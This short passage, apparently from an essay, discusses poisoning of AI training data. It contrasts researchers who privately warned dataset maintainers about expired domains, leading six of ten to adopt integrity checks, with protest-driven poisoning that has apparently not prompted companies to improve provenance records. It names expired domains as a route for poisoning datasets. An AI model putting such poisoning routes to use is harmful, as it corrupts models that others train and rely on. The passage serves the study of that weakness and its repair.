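Demonstrating a weakness has led to repairs before. After Carlini and colleagues warned ten dataset maintainers about expired domains, six adopted integrity checks. The researchers gave that warning privately and supplied a remedy, which makes it easier to act on than a protest. Protesters have created a similar incentive, but no AI company appears to have said that protest poisoning led it to improve its provenance records, and companies have cheaper ways to respond.
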